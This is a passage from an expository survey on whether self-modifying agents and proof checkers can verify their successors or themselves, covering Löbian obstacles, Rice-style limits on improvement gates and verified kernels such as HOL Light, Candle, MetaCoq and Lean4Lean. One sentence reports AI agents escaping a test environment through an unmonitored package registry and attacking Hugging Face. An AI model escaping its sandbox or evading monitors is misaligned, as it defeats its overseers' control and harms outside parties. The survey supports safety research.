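Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids this false theorem. It extends the language of T with a new symbol κ, which stands for a natural number whose value the axioms do not fix. For each formula φ, the enlarged theory Tκ has the extra axiom that if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

For a formula that does not mention κ, this amounts to "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". If Tκ could prove that κ > 0, Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. Tκ cannot prove this, because all its axioms also hold when κ = 0.

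The consistency proof assumes that T's own axioms are true of the natural numbers and proceeds by induction on the value of κ. When κ = 0, the new axioms hold automatically. If all the axioms hold when κ = n, then so does every theorem of Tκ, which is what the new axioms require when κ = n + 1. The axioms therefore hold for every value of κ, and every theorem that does not mention κ is true.

As an example, take an agent that has to preserve an archive. It acts only on a Tκ-proof that the archive will survive for the next κ steps, and building a successor takes one step. The successor has the same theory and the same rule. The parent can approve it as follows:

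1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the parent first proves that the archive survives the step in which it builds the successor.
3. The successor will act only on a Tκ-proof that the archive survives for κ steps from then on. The new axiom lets the parent conclude that it survives for κ − 1 steps.
4. One step plus κ − 1 steps makes κ steps, which is what the parent's own rule demands.

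The successor can give the same argument for its own successor, so no generation needs a weaker theory. Since the reasoning holds for every value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that the archive survives for any number of steps.

The agent cannot draw that conclusion, because it has proved survival only for κ steps. Its designer also has to restate the goal in terms of κ. This is easy when the goal is to prevent something from ever happening, since the designer can require that it not happen in the first κ steps, but many goals cannot be divided up this way. It is also unclear what κ would represent for an agent reasoning about the world. Tκ shows that tiling without loss of strength is possible, but it is much less convincing as a description of how an agent should reason.

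### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor keeps an ordinary theory T and changes what an agent must prove about its successor. He presents this as an old idea, which another forum user had proposed 13 years earlier.

In his example, a program decides whether to take some chocolate and whether to accept a given program Y as its successor. We want every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. Let Good(X) be the formula "in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with X, every program takes the chocolate". The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves Good(Y).

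Bot cannot accept a copy of itself. To prove Good(Bot), T would have to prove □Good(Y) → Good(Y) for every Y, including a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that Good(Y) is false for that program, so it would also prove that Good(Y) has no T-proof. T would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do.

Payor replaces Good with a formula Good* that refers to itself:

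- Good*(X) holds if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □Good*(Y).

The diagonal lemma supplies such a formula, because Good* refers to itself only inside □. Let Bot* take the chocolate and accept Y when T proves Good*(Y). Then Good*(Bot*) reduces to the claim that, for every Y, □Good*(Y) implies □Good*(Y). T proves this immediately, so Bot* accepts a copy of itself. Payor also shows that Bot* accepts Bot and every successor that Bot would have accepted.

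T now proves less about later generations. Good*(X) implies that X takes the chocolate, but it implies only that T proves X's successor does. An outside observer has to infer truth from provability at each succession, which requires a little more trust in T than the original design did.

To see the difference, let U be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. U is consistent if PA is, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But U proves that U is inconsistent, and hence that U proves every statement, including Good*(Y) for every Y. If Bot* uses U, it will accept any program X that takes the chocolate, even one that accepts every successor offered to it. X may then hand over to a program that refuses the chocolate.

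Bot would have rejected X even if it also used U. U can verify by computation that X accepts a program that refuses chocolate, which refutes Good(X). Bot therefore needs only a consistent theory, whereas Bot* needs a Σ1-sound one. If T is Σ1-sound and X accepts Y, T can verify the acceptance and conclude □Good*(Y), and the proof of Good*(Y) really exists.

Payor calls the construction brittle. It works because each program searches for a proof exactly where Good* requires one. Bot* does not accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof of Good*(Y) exists, since T would again need reflection to get from that proof to a proof of Good*(Y) itself. Yet anyone who trusts T would see that program as a reasonable successor.

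### The Gödel machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a program that uses proofs to decide when to rewrite itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. It rewrites any part of its code, including the proof searcher, as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful according to a fixed utility function.

A rewrite is "useful" here if it is better than leaving the code alone. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) requires the machine to prove that continuing to look for alternatives is not useful. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal. In *2006* (2007), a history of AI, he notes that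 these rewrites include ones that destroy the proof searcher.

A rewrite that installs a new proof searcher is the difficult case, because its usefulness depends on the further rewrites that the new searcher will approve. The machine can prove that the new searcher will approve only rewrites it has proved useful, but it needs reflection to conclude that those rewrites will be useful. The value of keeping the old searcher is just as hard to establish, because it also depends on future proofs.

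In some cases the machine can avoid the problem by comparing the two programs directly, for instance by proving that the new searcher finds the same proofs in less time. It could also prove that it will do best without further rewrites. Schmidhuber's criterion gives no general argument for the cases in between, and Yudkowsky called it underspecified for agents with limited computing power.

The initial axioms describe the hardware, the original software, the goal, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine's rewrites are optimal only if these axioms are true. If one of them overstates how reliable the memory is, the machine may correctly derive that a rewrite is useful and then crash when it runs the new code. Its rule for rewriting does not test the axioms.

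*Goedel Machines* ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. This would save time, but a mistake in any of them would enter the trusted base unchecked. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would probably require a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher.

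More recent systems have kept the Gödel machine's name but no longer rely on proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems now rely on statistical approximations, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, depends on external benchmarks. Such tests can show that a new version performs better on average, but relying on them brings back the risk at each step that Yudkowsky wanted proofs to remove.

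### A successor with a stronger logic

In 1939 Alan Turing studied the effect of repeatedly strengthening a theory by adding the claim that it is consistent. The first stage is T, the next is T + Con(T), and each later stage adds the consistency of the one before. After an infinite run of stages, the next one collects the axioms of all of them, and the process continues. Solomon Feferman published a general study of these progressions in 1962, including stronger ones that add uniform reflection at each stage. PA₀, PA₁ and PA₂ are the first three stages of such a progression. Agents that practise descending trust move to earlier stages, although an agent that wanted a more capable successor would have to move to a later one.

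Because of Gödel's second theorem, each stage adds a new assumption. Someone who believes that all of PA's theorems are true has good reason to accept PA₁, but a checker for PA can verify only that the new axioms have the right form, not that there is good reason to accept them.

The new assumption can also be false, or even make the extended theory inconsistent. The theory U described above is consistent, but it proves that U is inconsistent, so U + Con(U) is contradictory. If the starting theory is sound, each finite stage is sound too, but if it is only consistent, a later stage may be inconsistent.

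At infinite stages there is a further problem. Take any true claim that every number has some property P that a computation can test. Turing proved that some version of the stage just after the first infinite one proves the claim. This might seem to offer a way past Gödel's theorem. But to define an infinite stage S, one needs a program that lists the earlier stages, and Turing's proof hides the claim in that program:

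1. The program lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and tests P on each number as it goes.
2. If it ever finds a number without P, it lists S + Con(S) as one of the stages that make up S.
3. In that case S would contain Con(S) and prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem S would be inconsistent.
4. S + Con(S) has an axiom saying that S is consistent, so it concludes that every number has P.

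To know that the program describes a legitimate infinite stage, we must already know that it never takes the branch in line 2, and therefore that every number has P. If some number lacked P, S would be inconsistent. Feferman proved that his progressions based on uniform reflection reach every true sentence of arithmetic, but choosing the right description of a stage again requires information that the starting theory does not supply. A rule that let a checker adopt any theory described as "the next stage" would therefore be unsafe unless something else established that the description was legitimate.

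*climber*, a project written for the proof assistant Lean, puts this check in a separate system. A proposer, planned to be a language model in the full version, suggests new axiom schemas. Lean's kernel admits a schema only if it comes with a soundness proof in a separate metalanguage. The theory can therefore grow stronger without anyone trusting the proposer, but only as far as the logic used for the soundness proofs allows, and that logic remains in the trusted base.

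#### Paying for reflection with a large cardinal

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) provides the clearest working example of a stronger assumption. HOL4 is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual objects. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, on the assumption that a large cardinal exists.

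A large cardinal is an infinite size so great that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that anything has it. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted their assumption to match the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller ones by forming power sets or by combining fewer sets than the cardinal itself. In HOL they expressed it as the existence of a sufficiently large type, where a type is roughly a collection of objects. Their argument for a formula φ then has four steps:

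1. They use the large type to build a model of HOL inside HOL, a structure in which all of HOL's axioms and rules hold.
2. Since HOL's rules are sound, any provable formula is true in the model.
3. They show that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it.
4. If φ is provable, it is therefore true in the model, and so φ holds.

This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because reflection for HOL without the large-cardinal assumption is derived in a stronger theory, HOL with that assumption. If a successor also used the assumption as an axiom, this guarantee would not cover its proofs, and the parent would need a further assumption to cover them. Fallenstein and Kumar also describe an extension called model polymorphism, for which they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

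The implementation also tested how well the theory translates into software. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports difficulties that were not obvious from earlier theoretical work. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one theorem to apply to many types at once. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy models of agents in HOL next.

### Is a safety proof for each change enough?

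Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, doubted that any of this was necessary. In an online discussion with Fallenstein, he proposed that a system should require a safety proof with each change to its code. The system would have to reject some safe changes because they have no such proof, but he did not think this would be very restrictive, since the system could choose changes that are easy to verify. For instance, it might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every transition that could occur between them. Checking for a path to a bad group is then a routine computation.

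Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this rule. The Löbian obstacle arises when we ask why the rule itself is safe, not because some safe programs are hard to recognise. Steinhardt would presumably answer that the system changes only when it has proved the change safe, and that what it has proved is true. Fallenstein pointed out that the system cannot use this answer when it considers a successor that will follow the same rule.

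Fallenstein thought this mattered because of long chains of successors. The first system cannot examine the design of the millionth, which a far more capable system will have built on principles the first does not understand. The first system therefore needs a general argument that every system in the chain will build only safe successors. Steinhardt was not persuaded that such chains were a good model, and he asked for concrete examples. The cases he knew from AI and program verification suggested that they were not. Fallenstein could offer formal toy models but no realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, since nobody knew how to specify one.

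Another reader, commenting on *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, objected that even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would undermine both the Löbian argument and the proposed solution. The reply granted that a real system would have to reason with probabilities, and that nobody yet understood well how to apply them to logical claims.

Steinhardt's rule is enough when people replace a checker one version at a time, because they can demand a specific proof for each new version and their confidence in the logic comes from outside the checker. Fallenstein's difficulty arises when a system must approve a successor in advance and without outside help, and that successor will make its own replacements.

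Payor's result brings the two positions closer together. Bot* follows a rule much like Steinhardt's and can prove that its copy follows the same rule. It still cannot prove that every later program will take the chocolate, so anyone who wants that assurance has to trust T.

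## A different limit: no procedure judges every change correctly

Steinhardt accepted that his rule would reject some safe changes. Any program that always gives an answer and never approves a bad change must also reject some safe ones, whatever logic it uses. This limit follows from computability theory, not from Löb's theorem.

In 1936 Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. The usual modern version is the halting problem, which no program can solve: deciding, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Faithfulness is such a property, because it depends only on which formulas and proofs a checker accepts. So no program can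 decide, for every program, whether that program is a faithful checker.

Because of Löb's theorem, a system may be unable to approve even an exact copy of itself, but a stronger logic can remove that obstacle. Rice's theorem implies that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, however strong its logic. This does not show that any particular program is hard to judge, since one of two trivial procedures, "always accept" or "always reject", gives the right answer for it.

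### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to systems that propose changes to themselves. The October 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it comes with a Lean formalisation of its three main theorems. In the model, p is the current program and q is a proposed replacement. A score J, which need not be computable, measures how good a program really is. A gate V is a program that reads p and q and always answers "accept" or "reject".

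- V is reliable, or sound, if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is non-conservative, or complete, if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

The first theorem is that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program outputs 1 when run on input 0, and let J be 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, one can write a program q that does the following on input 0:

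1. It obtains a copy of its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
2. It runs V on p and q.
3. If V accepts, it outputs 0. If V rejects, it outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not reliable. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

The argument assumes that V always halts. If V ran forever on q, then q would also run forever and score 0, so V would have made no mistake. When p is known to score 0, a program that is allowed to run forever on some inputs can accept exactly the improvements by running q and accepting once q outputs 1.

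For safety, even this is impossible. In another preprint, *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) treat safety as the claim that no input ever leads to a violation. Running a program can reveal a violation, but no finite number of runs can cover every input. Suppose some procedure accepted every safe program and no unsafe one, perhaps running forever on the unsafe ones. We could run it alongside a search for violations, and one of the two would always finish. That would decide safety for every program, which Kang and Kim show is impossible under mild assumptions about what counts as a violation.

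Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But their proof supplies an explicit program that defeats the gate, and the same technique works against some attempts to avoid their theorem.

### Search, randomness and secrecy

A self-improving system might only need to find one good candidate, not judge every one. Moser and colleagues' second theorem concerns a searcher, a program that looks for an improvement in a list of proposals and may read the code that generates the list. It must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and must never return anything else. Any such searcher fails on a list that starts with a certain program q and otherwise contains only copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, q is not an improvement.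 If it does not, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. If it always stops, however the coins land, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair. A deterministic program could go through them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least one half. That program would always be right, which the first theorem shows is impossible. But this result concerns the error on every possible pair, so it does not rule out a statistical rule that is usually right about the changes people actually propose.

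Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an opponent from writing q, but a program on which the gate errs still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program. They leave open whether the person would judge correctly.

Kang and Kim consider whether a better source of candidate answers would help, such as an AI model trained on every proof ever written. They combine a program that proposes answers, a verifier that checks each one, and a rule for when to stop. If no procedure can decide which problems have an answer, this combination fails to find an answer for infinitely many problems that have one. If it failed on only finitely many, we could list and correct those failures to get a decision procedure. A better model finds more answers before the rule stops the search, but its failure to find one does not show that none exists.

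### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by making the score easier to compute. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time spent generating each one, runs each for T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than p. It always finishes, and it finds an improvement in the timed score if those proposals contain one. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the searcher, which runs q, all within T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

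The guarantee covers only the timed score, and a series of updates can raise that score while making the program worse. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for any to count, giving it a timed score of 0 and a true score of 10. After the first update, it solves one task quickly, gets another wrong, and remains slow on the other eight, so its timed score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, and the gate has correctly approved each update because each raised the timed score. Testing with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

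Real computers have finite memory, so a program could in principle also avoid the time limit by checking every state of the machine, but there are too many states to do this in practice. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. Even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 states, and real machines have billions of bits.

### Two broader claims about AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion. This June 2026 preprint argues that a self-modifying system can have its continued safety certified only once its behaviour has stopped changing. The main theorem concerns an update rule that turns each program into a successor, where the successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour. It assumes that:

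- a program that never returns any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Rice's theorem implies that, under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

The paper then infers that no algorithm can predict whether the successor will be safe, even if we already know that the current program is. That does not follow, and the paper's own example refutes it. In that example, "safe" means returning an output for every input, and the update makes a program return an output only on input 0. The successor is never safe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem's question is undecidable in this example because no algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe, which the inference assumes we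 know.

The claim that a system must stop changing is also false. A counterexample, using the same meaning of "safe", is a rule that adds 2 to all of a program's outputs if its output on 0 is even, and otherwise replaces the program with one that never stops. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the first program returns its input, its successors return the input plus 2, plus 4, plus 6 and so on. The behaviour changes at every update, yet a short proof by induction shows that every successor is safe.

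Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems covers verifiers that accept a program whenever its outputs on a finite set of inputs are correct. A program can pass by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is true, but the paper applies it to every computable verifier, arguing that each can inspect only a finite amount of behaviour. A proof checker does not have to sample behaviour, because a finite proof can cover every input. Kang and Kim describe the usual form of a safety proof, which uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step of the program, and rules out a violation.

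The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, and that each supervisor therefore needs another. The argument again leaves out proofs. A small, fixed checker can verify a proof about a far more complicated program, even if the proof comes from an untrusted source.

In the self-published *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack presents a theorem, checked in Lean, that no sufficiently expressive system can have a "total internal self-certifier", a procedure that the system runs on itself and that always answers correctly about a given property of behaviour. According to his *Research Abstracts*, the theorem requires, roughly, that a program can consult any such procedure and do the opposite of its verdict, and that the programs being judged can refer to themselves. The result is then a general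 form of the diagonal argument, and for ordinary programs it amounts to Rice's theorem. Spivack notes that such self-certifiers can exist where the condition on self-reference fails.

Lean's check supports the theorem as formally stated, but not the conclusions Spivack draws from it in prose. He writes that the theorem limits self-certification but not external verification. But the diagonal argument works wherever the judge runs, because q only has to run a copy of the judge. An outside program that must judge every candidate fails in the same way, and so does a panel of programs with a fixed voting rule, because the panel is itself a program. Spivack himself extends the limit to AI systems that judge others of the same type in *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*. The theorem gives no reason to want an outside check, though there are other good reasons, such as independent evidence.

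He also concludes that no version of a self-improving system can guarantee that the next version is safe. But the theorem only rules out a judge that is right about every possible upgrade. A system might still be able to prove that the one upgrade it intends to make is safe.

### What a checker gives up by requiring proofs

None of these theorems rules out a gate that accepts a change only when it comes with a proof. If the logic is sound and the checker is faithful, such a gate never approves a bad change. It always reaches a decision, because checking a given proof takes finite time, but it also rejects some good changes.

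Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, the gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change the gate would ever accept by trying all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because that would require recognising every program p that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would give a list of every real improvement, which no program can produce.

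For example, let C be a faithful checker for a sound logic L that includes arithmetic. Let D be a proposed replacement that gives the same answers as C, except that it accepts any formula whose accompanying file is an L-proof that D is faithful.

1. Suppose that L proves that D is faithful. Someone could then submit that proof together with the formula 0 = 1, and D would accept.
2. L does not prove 0 = 1, so D would be unfaithful, and L would have proved something false.
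3. L is sound, so it has no proof that D is faithful.
4. The exception therefore never applies, and D always gives the same answer as C.

D is a safe replacement for C, but a gate that requires an L-proof of faithfulness will never accept it. Anyone who trusts L can see that D is safe, because the argument above assumes only that L is sound, but a proof in L cannot use that assumption.

D is unnecessary, since C does the same job without the exception. More commonly, the gate refuses a useful change that has a proof nobody has found. It refuses both kinds of change in the same way, so a refusal is not evidence that a change is unsafe.

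As Steinhardt suggested, developers can reduce the loss by choosing designs that are easy to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can judge arbitrary AI models, but propose building systems from parts already proved to have the desired property. One of their designs adds a filter to a program that always stops. The filter checks each output and replaces any bad one with an output known to be acceptable. The filtered program is provably safe, and it behaves the same as the original if the original was already safe.

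This works only if a program can detect a bad output and every output passes through the filter. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software, and attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim describe the registry as a path that the environment's monitor did not cover. For a proof checker, the natural filter is to run the old checker on every proof the new one accepts. This is safe if the old checker is faithful, but it removes the benefit of a faster replacement.

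## What verified checkers have proved about themselves

A proof can establish that one particular checker is faithful, even though no program can judge every possible checker. Since the 1990s, several groups have written such proofs for working proof assistants or close models of them, often in the same system they were studying. Some proofs show only that the code follows its rules, while others also show that the rules never lead to a contradiction, which requires stronger assumptions.

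### Harrison's two proofs for HOL Light

John Harrison's HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Any program can search for proofs in it, but only a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml can create a theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison modelled this kernel inside HOL Light and proved two results:

- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
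- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.

In both cases the logic that supplies the proof is stronger than the logic it describes, so neither result contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

Each proof builds a model by assigning a set to every type, and shows that the inference rules preserve truth in that model. HOL has two basic types, truth values and individuals, and for any two types it has a type of functions from one to the other. Only the axiom of infinity specifies anything about the individuals, so without it a model needs just one individual. Such a model has two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four to truth values, and so on. Every type in it is finite, so they all fit inside one infinite set, and ordinary HOL can prove that such a set exists.

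With the axiom of infinity, the individuals must form an infinite set. The model then also needs a set as large as the collection of all sets of individuals, a larger one for sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to contain all of these. Axiom I asserts that one exists, by assuming a set that is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. Standard set theory proves that there is such a set, so the assumption is much weaker than the large cardinal that Fallenstein and Kumar needed for reflection. Apart from the treatment of infinity, Harrison's two proofs are almost identical.

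The hardest code to model was the function that replaces type variables. For example, suppose a function takes a truth value x and returns a fixed object, also called x, of an unspecified type α. HOL Light treats the two x's as different variables because they have different types. Replacing α with the type of truth values would make them the same variable and turn the constant function into the identity function, so the code must rename one of them first.

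Earlier versions of HOL had bugs in which the code failed to rename variables. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming, and that such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. His first result is therefore useful even though it concerns a weaker logic than the one people use. The proof would have been very hard to complete if the renaming code had been wrong.

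Harrison's model covers the ten inference rules and the axioms, but not the rules for defining new constants and types. It also simplifies OCaml, for example by ignoring an optimisation that compares memory addresses and by leaving out functions that might run forever. Harrison knew of one real weakness outside the model. OCaml's strings were mutable, so a program could alter names inside terms that the kernel was supposed to protect.

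Leaving out definitions matters because early versions of HOL had an error in exactly that part of the logic. They allowed a constant's definition to mention a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Define c to mean "type α has exactly two members". The constant c is a truth value, so its type does not mention α.
2. Replace α with the type of truth values. There are two of them, so c is true.
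3. Replace α with the type of functions from truth values to truth values. There are four of them, so c is false.

Harrison also considered whether a bug in HOL Light had let a false correctness proof through. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Mark Adams later imported the self-verification into another system, HOL Zero. This provides evidence from outside HOL Light, which HOL Light's check of itself cannot provide.

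### Where the stronger assumption becomes necessary

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) applied Harrison's division to a simpler version of higher-order logic, which they formalised in Isabelle/HOL. To find the exact point at which the certifying logic must be stronger than the logic it certifies, they compared two ways of requiring infinitely many individuals.

One way is to add infinitely many axioms, stating that there are at least two individuals, at least three, and so on. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves that the result is consistent, because any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a finite model with enough individuals makes all of those true.

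The other way is to add the single axiom that HOL Light uses, which asserts that some function from individuals to individuals is one-to-one but not onto. No finite model satisfies this axiom, so the argument from finite models fails. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that no other consistency proof in plain Isabelle/HOL can succeed. With this axiom and the axiom of choice, the logic can reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL, so a consistency proof would conflict with Gödel's theorem. They did not formalise this last step.

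The single axiom implies all the others, but they do not imply it, as Benzmüller and Kirchner prove with a model that has infinitely many individuals but only some of the functions between them, and none of the kind the axiom requires. The stronger assumption is therefore needed to guarantee such a function, not to guarantee infinitely many individuals. With this function, one can build arithmetic by taking an individual outside its range as 0 and the function as "add one".

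For the logic with this axiom, Benzmüller and Kirchner assume a set-theoretic universe similar to Harrison's. They proved theorems about the rules of the logic and did not verify any checker's code.

### From the rules to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016) extended Harrison's work to the rules for definitions. They proved that the inference system of HOL Light's kernel, including these rules, is sound, and verified an implementation. The faulty definition rule would have blocked their proof because it requires the constant c to have two truth values, which no model allows.

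Harrison added the extra assumption, I, as an axiom, while Kumar and colleagues made theirs a condition of the theorem, which states that the logic is sound if a suitable set-theoretic universe exists. HOL4, the proof assistant they used, therefore needs no new axiom, but anyone who wants to conclude that the logic is sound still has to accept the condition.

The same line of work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. In *Candle* (2022), Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues prove that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The extended version, *Candle* (2025), presents the same theorem. Candle runs the CakeML compiler internally, so users can write and run proof-search programs while working in it, as they can in HOL Light. The theorem also covers the facts those programs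 export.

The Candle theorem closes most of the gap that Harrison left between his model and the running program. It is about the machine code itself, so mutable strings and exceptions are no longer a separate concern. It still depends on the set-theoretic assumption, a formal description of the processor, and HOL4, which checked the proof. HOL4 verified Candle much as Coq certified the F* typechecker. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as Candle but is a different program, so Candle did not, strictly speaking, verify itself.

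Since the first proof, the group has also added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023). The function made some proofs by evaluation several orders of magnitude faster. Adding an optimisation to a kernel normally risks its soundness, so the group extended the soundness proof to cover the function, which gave the new kernel the same guarantee as the old one.

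### Why MetaCoq assumes normalization

Coq's logic is a type theory, in which a formula is a type and a proof is a program of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking a program's type. Types can contain computations, so Coq's checker may need to compute to establish, for example, that "list of length 2 + 2" and "list of length 4" are the same type. These comparisons always finish if the type theory is normalizing, meaning that every well-typed term reaches a form that no further computation can simplify.

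In 1997 Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner verified a complete small proof assistant in Coq. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) reports that they proved normalization for its logic, the Calculus of Constructions, and built a simple interactive interface on the certified kernel. They could prove normalization in Coq because this calculus is only a fragment of Coq's logic. It lacks inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which a user defines by listing the ways to construct their members. It also lacks Coq's infinite hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are types.

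The MetaCoq project set out to verify a checker for Coq's actual logic. This is a much larger task. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* puts the existing kernel at about 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus 10,000 lines of C for fast computation. Sozeau and colleagues proved in Coq that their checker is correct and complete, assuming that the type theory is normalizing. This means that the checker accepts exactly the programs that have the stated type under the formalised rules.

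They could not have removed this assumption by working harder, because normalization implies consistency by a short argument:

1. Suppose that t is a proof of False that relies on no axioms or other assumptions.
2. If the theory is normalizing, then t computes to some term v that cannot be simplified further.
3. Computation preserves types, so v is also a proof of False.
4. A fully simplified term of an inductive type, if it relies on no assumptions, must begin with one of the type's constructors, the basic ways of making its members.
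5. False is an inductive type with no constructors, so v cannot exist, and neither can t.

MetaCoq proves that computation preserves types, and step 4 needs only an ordinary analysis of what simplified terms can look like. If Coq also proved normalization for its full logic, it would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. MetaCoq therefore has to assume normalization.

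The proof that the checker follows the rules needs this assumption because Coq accepts a function only if it always finishes. MetaCoq's checker compares types by computing, so it can be defined as an ordinary Coq function only if that computation is known to end.

Coq can prove normalization for smaller theories. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* explains that one can hope to prove the consistency of a theory with n universes only in a theory with n + 1. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* presents a Coq proof of normalization and a verified type checker for a theory with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality types and one universe. The proof uses a few more universes than the theory it describes but no additional axioms. This is stronger evidence than MetaCoq offers, but it covers a much smaller language.

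In 2021, MetaCoq's specification also did not yet cover machine integers, floating-point numbers, or a recent addition to Coq that treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, adds that MetaCoq could not yet check Coq's standard library because it lacked two features the library uses. He also notes that MetaCoq assumes the correctness of the guard checker, the part of Coq that tests whether recursive definitions terminate. The guard checker has caused soundness bugs before, so it is one of the places where verification would help most.

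The project improved the specification. Published accounts described an idealised system, so the team had to reconstruct from the OCaml code how Coq compares versions of an inductive type in different universes. Before that, no one could have verified this area of the kernel, because its rules had not been stated precisely.

### Lean4Lean and a checker that may give up

Normalization fails in Lean, another proof assistant based on type theory. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a well-typed term whose computation never ends, and Carneiro shows that this can make Lean's comparison of types run forever. Lean can still be consistent, because normalization is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. In 2019 Carneiro proved Lean consistent, assuming that set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but his proof does not directly cover some features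 added to Lean since then.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean. To guarantee that it stops, he limits how deeply certain functions can call one another, and the checker reports an error when it reaches the limit. A proof that the checker follows the rules therefore doesn't have to show that computation always ends, but the checker may reject some correct proofs. A limit of 1,000 nested calls is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In a test on one laptop, this took Lean4Lean about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original C++ kernel.

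That proof is still incomplete. While formalising the theory in 2024, Carneiro found an error in a lemma he had published in 2019. The original argument sorted typing derivations into levels and required that substituting a term from level j into one from level i give a result at the higher of the two levels, but the result may be as high as level i + j. Carneiro therefore no longer had a proof that all types of a given term are equal under Lean's rules. He could still prove consistency another way, but the correctness of the checker depends on some version of this property.

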